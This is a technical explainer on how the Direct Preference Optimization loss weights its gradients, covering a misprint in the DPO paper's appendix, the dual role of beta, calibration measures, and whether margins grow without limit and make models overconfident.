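# How the DPO loss weights its gradients, and whether it makes models overconfident

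## What DPO trains, and three meanings of confidence

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on prompts that each come with two responses and a label recording which one a judge preferred. The judge may be a person or, very often, another language model. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed the method as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first fit a separate reward model to such comparisons, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that score well. DPO replaces both steps with a single loss function that an ordinary training loop can minimise.

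Developers still use DPO, usually as one of several training stages. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) placed it between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) placed it after both. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), by contrast, describes a recipe that goes straight from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) judges that DPO and its relatives perform slightly worse than reinforcement learning, but that developers of leading models still use them extensively because they are simple.

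### Probabilities of tokens and of responses

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks quickly as the response gets longer. If each of 200 tokens has probability 0.3, the response has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰⁵. Even a good response can have a probability this low, because the total probability of 1 is spread over a huge number of possible responses.

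For this reason, people work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The 200-token response has a log-probability of about −241 nats. A nat is the unit of natural logarithms, and a difference of one nat is a factor of about 2.72 in probability. Real values are similar. Zephyr-7b-beta is an open chat model that its developers trained with DPO on responses ranked by GPT-4. Its model card, Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-beta / README.md*, gives average log-probabilities of −299 for preferred responses and −340 for rejected ones at the end of training.

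### From preferences to a loss

DPO normally starts from a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train it to imitate good example responses. They then freeze a copy as the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and DPO measures every change in probability against it. The model that keeps learning, $\pi_\theta$, is identical to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ at the first step.

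Turning comparisons into a training signal takes an assumption about judges, and DPO takes it from the Bradley-Terry model. Each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and the chance that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards. With $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the rejected one:

$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

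The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give 0.5, a lead of one unit gives 0.73, and a lead of three units gives 0.95. The model is a simplification because it cannot represent a judge who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

The other ingredient is the objective that RLHF pursues, a high average reward minus a penalty for leaving the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

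KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which here is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses that the trained model produces. It is zero when the trained and reference models agree. The constant β sets how strongly divergence is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: a reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it learned from, and without a penalty the language model can lose its variety and settle on single high-reward answers. So even before DPO existed, the KL penalty in RLHF was meant partly to keep probability from concentrating on a few responses.

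This objective has an exact solution. Lambert works through the algebra: regroup the terms, and the objective turns into a divergence between π and one particular distribution, plus a term that π cannot affect. A divergence is never below zero and reaches zero only when the two distributions match, so that distribution is the optimum:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

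The formula multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to 1. $Z(x)$ is hard to compute because it requires summing over every possible response. Reward has a stronger effect when β is smaller. A one-unit lead in reward multiplies the odds between two responses by about 7 when β is 0.5, and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

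DPO reads this equation backwards. Solving it for the reward, with $x$ and $y$ left out to keep the line short, gives

$$r = \beta\,\Big(\log Z + \log\frac{\pi^*}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big)$$

Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ is the same for both and cancels in the difference between their rewards. The remaining terms can be computed from the two models. The term $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for a response is its implicit reward, which is why the DPO paper's subtitle calls a language model "secretly a reward model".

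Three symbols now cover everything the loss depends on. The log-ratio gap Δ measures how far the log-odds of the preferred against the rejected response have moved since the start of training. The margin $m$ is the preferred response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's, which is the same movement multiplied by β. The loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the trained model implicitly gives to the judge's actual choice:

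$$\Delta = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}, \qquad m = \beta\Delta, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(m)$$

Training minimises the average of this loss over the pairs. At the start every Δ is zero, so every $\sigma(m)$ is 0.5 and the loss for every pair is log 2, about 0.693. For $\sigma(m)$ to reach 0.9, the margin has to reach 2.2. With β at 0.1 that takes a Δ of 22 nats, which multiplies the odds between the two responses by roughly 3.5 billion. In long responses, a change this large can come from small changes to each token. Spread evenly over two responses of 200 tokens each, it changes the probability of each token by about 5 or 6 per cent.

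The Zephyr run went further than this. Hugging Face reports an average margin of 3.80 on the evaluation set, and the logged rewards and log-probabilities imply a β of 0.1, so the average Δ was about 38 nats. Δ measures only the change from the reference model, which already favoured the preferred responses by nearly 3 nats, so the full gap between preferred and rejected responses was about 41 nats.

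### One question, three probabilities

In discussions of DPO, people use "confidence" for at least three different quantities, which can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia. The preferred response is "The capital is Canberra." and the rejected one is "The capital is Sydney." The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.02 and 0.04. After DPO with β = 0.1, the model gives them probabilities of 0.03 and 0.0006.

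Preference confidence is $\sigma(m)$, the probability that the trained model implicitly gives to the preferred response winning the comparison. Training has moved the odds of Canberra against the other response from 1:2 to 50:1, a hundredfold shift, so Δ is 4.6 nats. Because β is small, the margin is only 0.46 and preference confidence is 0.61, not far above the 0.5 of a coin toss.

The probability of the response, by contrast, is 0.03 for the Canberra sentence. Most of the other 97 per cent may well be spread over different wordings of the same answer, such as "Canberra." or "It's Canberra, not Sydney." A single token can be much more probable than the response containing it. Once the model has written "The capital is", the probability that the next token is "Canberra" could be as high as 0.98.

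The third meaning is the model's confidence that the answer is true, in this case that Canberra is the capital. No single number inside the model clearly represents this, so researchers have to estimate it. They can add up the probabilities of all the wordings that name Canberra, turn the question into a multiple-choice one and read off the probability of the right letter, or ask the model to state a percentage. If the estimate is 0.95, the model's "confidence" on this one question is 0.61, 0.03 or 0.95, depending on which meaning is used.

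These numbers can also change independently. Rafailov and colleagues use the case of a misconception that half of all people believe. A good model should know that the belief is common, but it should not assert the belief in half of its answers. How often a model makes a claim is therefore a poor guide to how likely the claim is to be true. Preferences are also a poor guide, since a judge may reject a correct answer for being long-winded, and a high $\sigma(m)$ on that pair reflects the judge's preference about style. In multiple-choice tests where the whole answer is one letter, the probability of that token also serves as the measure of confidence in the truth. Such tests are convenient for this reason, but they provide little evidence about how the model behaves when it writes a paragraph.

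### When a probability is too high

A model is calibrated when its probabilities match how often it is right, and overconfident when they are higher than that. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines perfect calibration as the condition that, among all predictions made with confidence $p$, a share $p$ is correct, for every $p$ from 0 to 1. A probability of 0.99 is therefore not overconfident in itself. If a model gives 0.99 to a thousand answers and 990 of them are right, those probabilities are calibrated.

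No finite test can check every value of $p$, so researchers sort answers into bins of similar confidence and compare averages within each bin. Take a bin of 100 answers, each with a confidence of 0.9, of which 70 are correct. Average confidence is 0.9, accuracy is 0.7, and the gap is 0.2. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages such gaps over all bins, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

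$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\,\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\,\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $n$ is the total. If the same test had another 300 answers at 0.6 confidence, with 180 of them correct, that bin would have no gap, and the ECE would be a quarter of 0.2, or 0.05.

ECE uses the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy, so it doesn't show which is larger. A bin with confidence 0.7 and accuracy 0.9 adds as much to the ECE as the overconfident bin above, so a rise in ECE is evidence of overconfidence only if confidence also exceeds accuracy. A low ECE also doesn't make a model useful. A model that is right half the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.5 has an ECE of zero, but its confidence can't be used to tell good answers from bad.

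Preference confidence can also be miscalibrated, as it was in the Zephyr run. Hugging Face reports an evaluation loss of 0.75, worse than the 0.693 of a model that gives every pair even odds. Shrinking all the margins by a suitable common factor would have lowered the loss, so the model was overconfident about which response the judge preferred. The average margin of 3.80 corresponds to a $\sigma(m)$ of 0.98, while the trained model ranked only 78 per cent of the evaluation pairs the way the labels did. That gap alone would not establish overconfidence, because the average of many sigmoids is not the sigmoid of the average. These figures do not show whether the model also became overconfident about facts.

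### The claim in question

DPO multiplies each pair's update by β and by $\sigma(-m)$, which falls as the margin grows, so the updates shrink as the model becomes more confident. The common explanation that training feeds on itself and ends in overconfidence wrongly assumes that the updates grow. Some of the confusion may come from variants of DPO in which a reward model supplies a probability in place of a hard label, as *Ministral 3* (2026) describes. *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) notes that the training signal in such a scheme is stronger when the reward model's confidence is high, but this is the reward model's confidence in the label, not the confidence of the model being trained.

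The corrected account still leaves open whether DPO makes models overconfident. The DPO loss is the standard loss of a two-way classifier, and Guo and colleagues found that modern image classifiers were often overconfident. They pointed out that once a network gets almost all of its training examples right, it can still lower its loss by raising its confidence. They did not claim to have proved the cause, and *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) later reported that some newer families of networks were both accurate and well calibrated. DPO's shrinking weight therefore may or may not prevent extreme probabilities. The answer may also differ between the model's confidence in a preference, in a response and in the truth of what it writes.

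## The gradient and its weight, which falls as the margin grows

The gradient of the loss, written $\nabla_\theta$, lists how fast the loss would rise with a small increase in each of the model's parameters, θ. A training step changes the parameters by a small amount in the opposite direction, which lowers the loss. The loss for one pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$. Its gradient is the rate at which the loss changes with the margin, $m$, multiplied by the rate at which the margin changes with each parameter.

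The first slope follows from two properties of the sigmoid. Its derivative is $\sigma(m)(1-\sigma(m))$, and $1-\sigma(m)$ equals $\sigma(-m)$. So

$$\frac{d}{dm}\big[-\log\sigma(m)\big] = -\frac{\sigma'(m)}{\sigma(m)} = -\big(1-\sigma(m)\big) = -\sigma(-m)$$

For the second slope, recall that the margin is β times the gap Δ, which contains two log-probabilities from the trained model and two from the reference model. The reference model stays frozen, so its terms are constants and drop out:

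$$\nabla_\theta\, m = \beta\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

Multiplying the two slopes gives the gradient for one pair:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\beta\;\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

Rafailov and colleagues give this formula in Section 4 of the DPO paper, and Lambert reaches the same result in a separate derivation.

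The bracket sets the direction of the update. Each training step goes against the gradient, so with the minus sign in front, the step raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so every token of both responses contributes to the bracket. Because the bracket contains gradients of log-probabilities, the term for a rejected response does not shrink just because that response has become rare. Developers set the constant β before training.

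The remaining factor, $\sigma(-m)$, is the gradient weight. It depends on how far the model has already separated the pair, and it is the same for every token in the pair. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, compares it to an adaptive learning rate that is around 0.5 while the model can't distinguish the two responses and close to zero once the model clearly favours the preferred one.

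The weight also equals one minus the preference confidence, so it is the trained model's implied probability that the judge would choose the other response. At the start of training, every margin is zero and every weight is 1/2. If training on other pairs moves this pair the wrong way, to a margin of −5, its weight rises to 0.993. At a margin of +5, the weight is 0.0067. In a batch with one pair of each kind, the wrongly ranked pair contributes about 148 times as much to the gradient if their bracketed terms are similar in size.

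Several other authors describe the weight correctly. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, write that it "decays as its margin grows". *BOPO* (2025), which applies preference training to combinatorial problems such as job scheduling, calls $1-\sigma$ the "confidence weight". The label misleadingly suggests a weight that rises with confidence, but the paper correctly explains that the gradient shrinks as the model becomes more confident.

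The margin measures change from the reference model, so DPO can count a pair as correctly ranked even when the trained model still gives the rejected response a higher probability. In an example from Roitman, the prompt asks for an explanation of quantum entanglement for a ten-year-old. The preferred response talks about magic coins and the rejected one reads like a textbook. The trained model gives them log-probabilities of −15.3 and −12.8, so it is about 12 times as likely to write the textbook version. Under the reference model the figures were −16.1 and −12.5, a ratio of about 37. The gap has moved 1.1 nats toward the preferred response, so with β at 0.1 the margin is 0.11 and the weight is 0.47.

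A high weight means the model's ranking of the two responses conflicts with the label, and sometimes the label is wrong. If an annotator marked the wrong response as preferred, a model that has learned to rank such responses sensibly will have a negative margin on that pair, so the pair will get a weight above one half.

### The misprint in Appendix A.4

Readers who look up the derivation in the appendix of the DPO paper will find a different result. In the notation used here, Appendix A.4 ends with

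$$-\,\beta\;\sigma(m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

Here the weight is $\sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the preferred response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's. It would start at 1/2, grow towards 1 as the model became more confident, and fall towards 0 on pairs that the model ranked badly wrong. Substituting the implicit rewards into this line doesn't give the gradient in Section 4, as Rafailov and colleagues say it does, because Section 4 has the rewards in the opposite order.

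The appendix contains two slips. It starts from a loss with $y_w$ and $y_l$ swapped, so the argument of the sigmoid is $-m$ instead of $m$. That loss would train the model to favour the rejected response, and its gradient is $+\beta\,\sigma(m)$ times the bracket. The last line keeps the weight from this reversed loss but has the minus sign from the correct one, so it is not the gradient of either loss.

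The printed weight is wrong because it would make the loss negative. The loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, so it can't be less than zero. At a margin of 2 it is 0.127. With the printed weight, it would be falling there by $\sigma(2) = 0.88$ per unit of margin, and faster at larger margins, so it would drop below zero before the margin reached 2.15. A direct calculation confirms the formula in Section 4. Raising the margin from 2 to 2.1 lowers the loss from 0.1269 to 0.1155, a rate of 0.114 per unit, which lies between $\sigma(-2) = 0.119$ and $\sigma(-2.1) = 0.109$.

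The misprint would not have affected training. Appendix B of the same paper gives code for the loss with the two responses in the right order. The code uses PyTorch, a machine-learning library that computes the gradient from the loss automatically. Someone who relied on Appendix A.4 alone would get the weight backwards.

### How far the probabilities move before the weight is small

With β at 0.1, a common setting, the weight falls with the gap as follows:

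| Gap Δ (nats) | Odds of preferred against rejected, multiplied by | Margin $m$ | Preference confidence $\sigma(m)$ | Gradient weight $\sigma(-m)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 2.2 × 10⁴ | 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| 20 | 4.9 × 10⁸ | 2 | 0.881 | 0.119 |
| 50 | 5.2 × 10²¹ | 5 | 0.993 | 0.0067 |

When the margin reaches 20 nats, training has multiplied the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by almost half a billion, but preference confidence is only 0.88. The weight is still nearly a quarter of its starting value.

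To find the gap at which the weight has become really small, say 0.01, set

$$\sigma(-m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}} = 0.01 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; e^{m} = 99 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; m \approx 4.6 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \Delta \approx \frac{4.6}{\beta}$$

With β at 0.1, this is 46 nats, or a factor of about 10²⁰ in the odds. If the whole change comes from a rejected response of 200 tokens, it is 0.23 nats a token, which makes each token about 21 per cent less likely on average.

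For larger margins the weight is close to $e^{-m}$, so at this β each additional 23 nats divides it by ten. The weight never reaches zero or changes sign, so a small enough step on this pair alone always widens the gap slightly, and the loss for a single pair has no minimum at any finite margin.

The Zephyr run ended with an average gap of about 38 nats on the evaluation pairs. A pair with exactly that gap has a weight of 0.02, but the average weight must have been above 0.11, because the model ranked 22 per cent of the pairs against their labels and each of those has a weight above one half. These weights are hypothetical, since the developers did not train on the evaluation pairs. If a training set had a similar spread of margins, the pairs on which the model disagreed with the labels would supply most of the total weight.

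### Why a larger β moves the model both more and less

β appears in the gradient twice. In terms of the gap, the strength of a pair's push is $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$. The β in front makes every update larger or smaller. The β inside the sigmoid sets how many nats of movement it takes for the weight to fall. These two effects work against each other once the model has begun to rank the pair correctly, as a comparison of two settings shows:

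| Gap Δ (nats) | Push at β = 0.1 | Push at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.073 | 0.497 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| 10 | 0.027 | 0.0033 |

At the start of training, the gradient weight is five times as large with β = 0.5 as with β = 0.1. The two weights are about equal near 5 nats, and by 10 nats the weight with β = 0.1 is eight times as large. A small increase in β raises the weight until the margin reaches about 1.28, where $m\,\sigma(m) = 1$ and the preference confidence is 0.78, and lowers it at larger margins.

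Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*, describe the same pattern in SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the reference model and averages log-probabilities over tokens. A larger β strengthens the gradient on wrongly ranked pairs and weakens it on well-separated ones. At a gap of 0.5, the gradient is close to zero when β is 10 but not when β is 5. (SimPO's values of β are larger because its gaps are per token.) In effect, β filters out the easy pairs. Fan and colleagues use this to explain results from β-DPO, another variant, where raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the win rate from 43 to 33 per cent on pairs with a small difference in reward but raised it from 7 to 31 per cent on pairs with a large difference.

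The two effects also explain why the literature contains opposite advice about β. According to *SP^2DPO* (2026), larger values enforce stronger updates and smaller ones keep the model closer to the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues imply the reverse when they introduce β as the strength of the penalty for leaving the reference model. Roitman's explanation of the loss describes a large β as making the model move "aggressively", but the table of recommended settings in the same chapter lists 0.01 as "very aggressive" and 0.5 as "very conservative".

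Most of the disagreement disappears when we separate how fast the model moves from how far it has to go. With plain gradient descent and a fixed learning rate, a larger β makes the first steps bigger, but it also shortens the distance to a given margin $m$, because $\Delta = m/\beta$. A preference confidence of 0.9 takes 22 nats at β = 0.1 but only 4.4 at β = 0.5. The run with the larger β has therefore usually moved further if training stops early, while the run with the smaller β ends up further from the reference model if training continues until the gradient weights are small. So the description in *SP^2DPO* fits the early steps, but it is wrong about the strength of the constraint in the objective that DPO comes from.

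Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, measured both effects by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open chat model, on the HelpSteer3 preference dataset. Kruzhilov used plain stochastic gradient descent with four values of β between 0.0005 and 0.01, and repeated each run with five random seeds. The size of the first gradients was proportional to β to within about 2 per cent, as the formula requires when every gap is zero. The model ended up farthest from the reference model at a middle value of β. The KL divergence on validation data reached 0.83 per token at β = 0.002 but 0.54 at β = 0.01, and with very small β the model hardly moved.

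A simple calculation gives a curve of this shape. Suppose that a pair stops mattering once its push falls below some threshold τ. Solving $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta) = \tau$ for the gap gives

$$\Delta^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\Big(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\Big), \qquad \beta > 2\tau$$

If β is below 2τ, the push is under the threshold from the first step and the model doesn't move. The gap is largest when β is about 4.6τ, where the margin equals the 1.28 found above, and shrinks again for larger β. Kruzhilov estimated τ at about 0.0006 for these runs, which puts the peak just under β = 0.003. Ordinary settings such as 0.1 or 0.5 are far above that, in the range where the model moves less as β increases.

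This describes the results more than it tests the theory, because the estimates of τ come from the same curve that the formula is meant to explain. The threshold also reflects several influences, including gradient noise, learning-rate decay and the length of training, so τ could be quite different in another run. The proportionality of the first gradients is stronger evidence, since it follows from the derivation without any fitted parameters.

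Most developers train language models with adaptive optimisers such as AdamW, rather than plain gradient descent. These optimisers divide each parameter's gradient by a running average of its recent size. This largely cancels the β in front of the sigmoid, so the β inside it has more influence on the result. Rafailov and colleagues also used an adaptive optimiser, RMSprop, with β set to 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. The cancellation isn't complete, since Kruzhilov found that training with AdamW also degraded when β was very small.

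Adaptive optimisers divide the gradient by a running measure of its recent size, which restores some of the step size lost when the DPO weights of all pairs fall together. A pair still loses influence if its weight falls while the others stay high. The weight is therefore a more reliable guide to a pair's influence relative to other pairs than to how far the model moves in each step.

The loss depends only on the product βΔ, so it is also a poor measure of how far the model has moved from the reference model. A loss of 0.127 on one pair corresponds to a gap of 20 nats at β = 0.1 but 4 nats at β = 0.5. Kruzhilov reports runs with nearly identical loss curves whose KL divergence from the reference model differed several-fold. Finding out whether DPO has made a model's probabilities extreme requires looking at the log-probabilities themselves.

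### Training without the weight

The DPO paper provides some evidence on what happens without the weight. It tests a baseline called unlikelihood, which raises $\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$ and lowers $\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$ directly, with an optional coefficient α between 0 and 1 on the second term. When α is 1, its gradient is DPO's bracket with a constant in place of $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$. The reference model enters DPO's gradient only through the weight, so the baseline's only possible connection to the reference model is a shared starting point.

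They ran this baseline at four values of α on their simplest task, writing positive continuations of film reviews. They left it out of the summarisation and dialogue comparisons because its responses there were generally meaningless. The appendix shows two of its attempts to summarise Reddit posts. Each has a word or two from the post, then repeats "when" dozens of times. On the same summarisation task, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written ones in about 61 per cent of comparisons.

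Rafailov and colleagues take this as a sign that the weighting matters, and attribute the failure to "unconstrained likelihood minimization". That is plausible, because with a constant weight, a pair that the model already ranks correctly by 50 nats counts as much as it did at the start, and the log-probability of the rejected response can fall without limit. The result also fits badly with the formula in Appendix A.4, under which the weight on a correctly ranked pair would never drop below one half. One would then expect DPO to break down in much the same way as the baseline, but it didn't.

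The baseline's failure on summaries is much weaker evidence that the weight must have the particular form $\sigma(-m)$. The evidence consists of two illustrative samples, reported without a value for α or a length of training. Constant-weight training takes larger steps for longer, so a lower learning rate or an earlier stop might have prevented some of the damage. A different weight that also fell as the margin grew might have worked equally well. The task seems to matter too, since the same baseline was usable enough to include in the sentiment experiment.

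A constant weight also may not always lead to gibberish. Kruzhilov proposes a version of the DPO loss without the β in front of the sigmoid. As β approaches zero, that loss becomes linear in the gap, so every pair has the same weight whatever the size of its gap. Kruzhilov regards this limit as useful but less regularised, and doesn't recommend it as a general replacement for DPO.

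## What minimises the loss, and when the margin has no limit

A gradient weight that shrinks without reaching zero slows the growth of the margin but doesn't stop it. Labels that disagree can stop it. Suppose many judges compare the same two responses, and a fraction $p$ of them prefer the first. Let $m$ be the margin of the first response over the second. Each judge who prefers the first adds a loss of $-\log\sigma(m)$, and each judge who prefers the second adds $-\log\sigma(-m)$. The average loss and its slope are

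$$\mathcal{L}(m) = -p\log\sigma(m) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-m), \qquad \frac{d\mathcal{L}}{dm} = -p\,\sigma(-m) + (1-p)\,\sigma(m) = \sigma(m) - p$$

Training moves the margin $m$ against the slope of the expected loss, so the expected push is proportional to $p - \sigma(m)$. The push is zero when $\sigma(m) = p$, at a margin of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. This is the only minimum because the slope always increases with $m$.

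With $p$ at 0.8, the push is 0.3 at the start and zero at a margin of 1.39. At a margin of 3 it is −0.15, so the margin shrinks. A label that favours the second response has a gradient weight of $\sigma(m)$, which grows as the model becomes more confident in the first. At a margin of 3, the 20 per cent of labels that favour the second response contribute a downward push of 0.19, and the other 80 per cent contribute an upward push of 0.04.

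Many preference datasets have only one label for each pair. For such a pair, $p$ is 1 and the push is $1-\sigma(m)$, which equals $\sigma(-m)$. The push never reaches zero, so no finite margin minimises the loss for that pair.

### When the labels never disagree

In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) argue that the KL penalty fails when judges always prefer one response to the other. The Bradley-Terry model can represent such a preference only with an infinite difference in reward. The optimal policy's odds of producing the preferred response over the rejected one grow exponentially with that difference, so the rejected response gets probability zero whatever the value of β. The penalty weakens gradually as preferences approach unanimity.

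They trace the problem to the log-odds of a response's win rate $p$, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which have no upper limit. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, DPO and RLHF both maximise an average of these log-odds, minus the KL penalty. Raising a win rate from 0.99 to 0.999 then adds as much to the log-odds as raising it from 0.5 to 0.91.

Truly unanimous preferences may be rare, but small samples often look unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give the example of a pair with a true $p$ of 0.8, for which a few labels could easily give an estimate of 1. Five independent judges would all agree about a third of the time. With a single judge, the estimate is always 0 or 1, and one time in five the judge picks the response that most judges would reject. The loss then pushes the margin without limit in the wrong direction.

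The same infinite rewards are optimal for the separate reward model in RLHF. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF is more robust in practice because developers regularise the reward model, so it underfits the labels and its rewards stay finite. The KL penalty can then limit how far the policy moves. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection, although developers can still stop training early. The paper's remedy, Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO), replaces the log-odds of a preference with its probability, which cannot exceed 1.

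Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues checked the argument on a toy problem with three possible responses, *a*, *b* and *c*, and no prompt. The labels ranked *a* above *b*, *b* above *c*, and *a* above *c*. They trained three numbers, one per response, for 18,000 steps and repeated each run with ten random seeds. DPO moved almost all the probability to *a* at every value of β they tried. This confirms the algebra in a setting close to its assumptions, but it is weak evidence about networks in which millions of responses share the same parameters.

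The paper describes another toy experiment, in which DPO removes a response that never wins a comparison. The printed dataset can't produce this result, because it has one label for *a* over *b*, one for *b* over *a*, and none involving *c*. With those labels $p$ is one half, so the starting point is already optimal and the gradient for *c* is zero. The intended dataset probably included comparisons that *c* loses.

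Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, describe all the solutions when no response appears in more than one pair and the model has a separate parameter for each response. The odds of the preferred response against the rejected one then go to infinity for every pair and every β. The loss reaches its lowest value whenever every rejected response has probability zero and every preferred response has a probability above zero. A model that almost always writes gibberish can therefore minimise the loss, as long as it gives each preferred response a tiny probability and each rejected response none.

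Assuming a separate parameter for each response is unrealistic. Fisch and colleagues argue that the assumption is closer to practice than it looks, because datasets usually have one or a few labels per pair while models have billions of parameters. Their argument depends on the model being able to fit each label separately, instead of having to learn rules that apply to many pairs.

### Why a nonzero slope does not prove divergence

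Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim about factual errors in *The Alignment Paradox*. Their Theorem 1 concerns a pair about a fact the reference model doesn't know, so both responses start out about equally improbable. It gives the slope of the loss with respect to Δ as $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, which is negative at every finite gap. From this they conclude that training drives the gap to infinity. They also conclude that the most likely first token's lead over the runner-up grows to infinity, and that the entropy of the first token, a measure of how widely its probability is spread, falls to zero.

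The slope is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Training changes the model's parameters, and each parameter affects many pairs. The total gradient can be zero while every pair still has a positive weight, because the gradients from different pairs cancel. The proof in the paper's appendix omits this case, which can occur even with a single pair of responses if its ten labels split eight to two.

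Gradients can cancel even when each pair has only one label. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention a second possible set of labels for their three responses, in which *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c*, and *c* beats *a*. The three margins always add up to zero, however many parameters the model has. By symmetry and convexity, the average loss is lowest when all three are zero. At that point each pair's gradient has a weight of one half, but the three gradients sum to zero, so the model doesn't change.

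Shared parameters can have the same effect. Suppose a model could learn only how strongly to favour shorter answers, and the shorter response wins in 80 of 100 training pairs. If adjusting that preference affected every pair equally, the loss would be lowest when the model gave the shorter response a preference confidence of 0.8. A model that could memorise each pair would instead increase all 100 margins without limit.

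When a model's margins are linear in its parameters, the loss has no minimum at finite parameter values exactly when some change of parameters raises at least one margin and lowers none. If a single change raises all the margins, statisticians call the data linearly separable. With more parameters than pairs, such a change exists as long as the pairs' gradients are linearly independent. Contradictory labels and cycles break that independence, but without them a model with billions of parameters and a modest number of pairs may come close to it. Huang and colleagues could therefore be right that the gap has no limit in many real datasets, even though their proof doesn't establish it.

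Their inference from the gap to certainty about the first token is weaker. Suppose the first token of the preferred response has probability 0.3, that of the rejected response has fallen to $10^{-20}$, and some third token has the remaining 0.7. The gap is enormous, but no first token is close to certain. If both responses begin with the same token, their gradients at that position cancel exactly, so the pair does not directly affect the first token's probability. The slope also doesn't depend on the assumption about unknown facts, and has the same form for a pair about style.

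In the same paper's experiments, the first token's lead over the runner-up grew in some models. During ten epochs (full passes through the training data) of DPO on Mistral-7B, an open model, the lead rose from 3.61 after the first epoch to 4.51 after the last. It gained about 0.15 per epoch at the start and 0.065 at the end. Qwen3-8B's lead stayed near 2.20. Huang and colleagues treat that model as a negative control and point to its high initial entropy. That fits poorly with Theorem 1, whose proof is about questions on which the reference model's probability is widely spread.

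### How fast the margin grows

Even when the margin has no limit, training may end long before it becomes extreme. A single isolated pair gives a useful estimate. Treat training as a continuous process, called gradient flow, in which each parameter moves at a speed equal to minus its gradient. The margin then grows at the rate $c\,\sigma(-m)$, where $c$ is the squared length of the margin's gradient. If $c$ stays constant,

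$$\frac{dm}{dt} = \frac{c}{1+e^{m}} \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; (1+e^{m})\,dm = c\,dt \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; m + e^{m} = ct + 1$$

The 1 on the right appears because the margin starts at zero. In a real network, $c$ changes during training, so the formula is only approximate.

| Margin $m$ | Training time $ct$ | Remaining loss | Odds multiplied by, at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.4 | 0.127 | 4.9 × 10⁸ |
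| 5 | 152 | 0.0067 | 5.2 × 10²¹ |
| 10 | 22,035 | 0.000045 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ |

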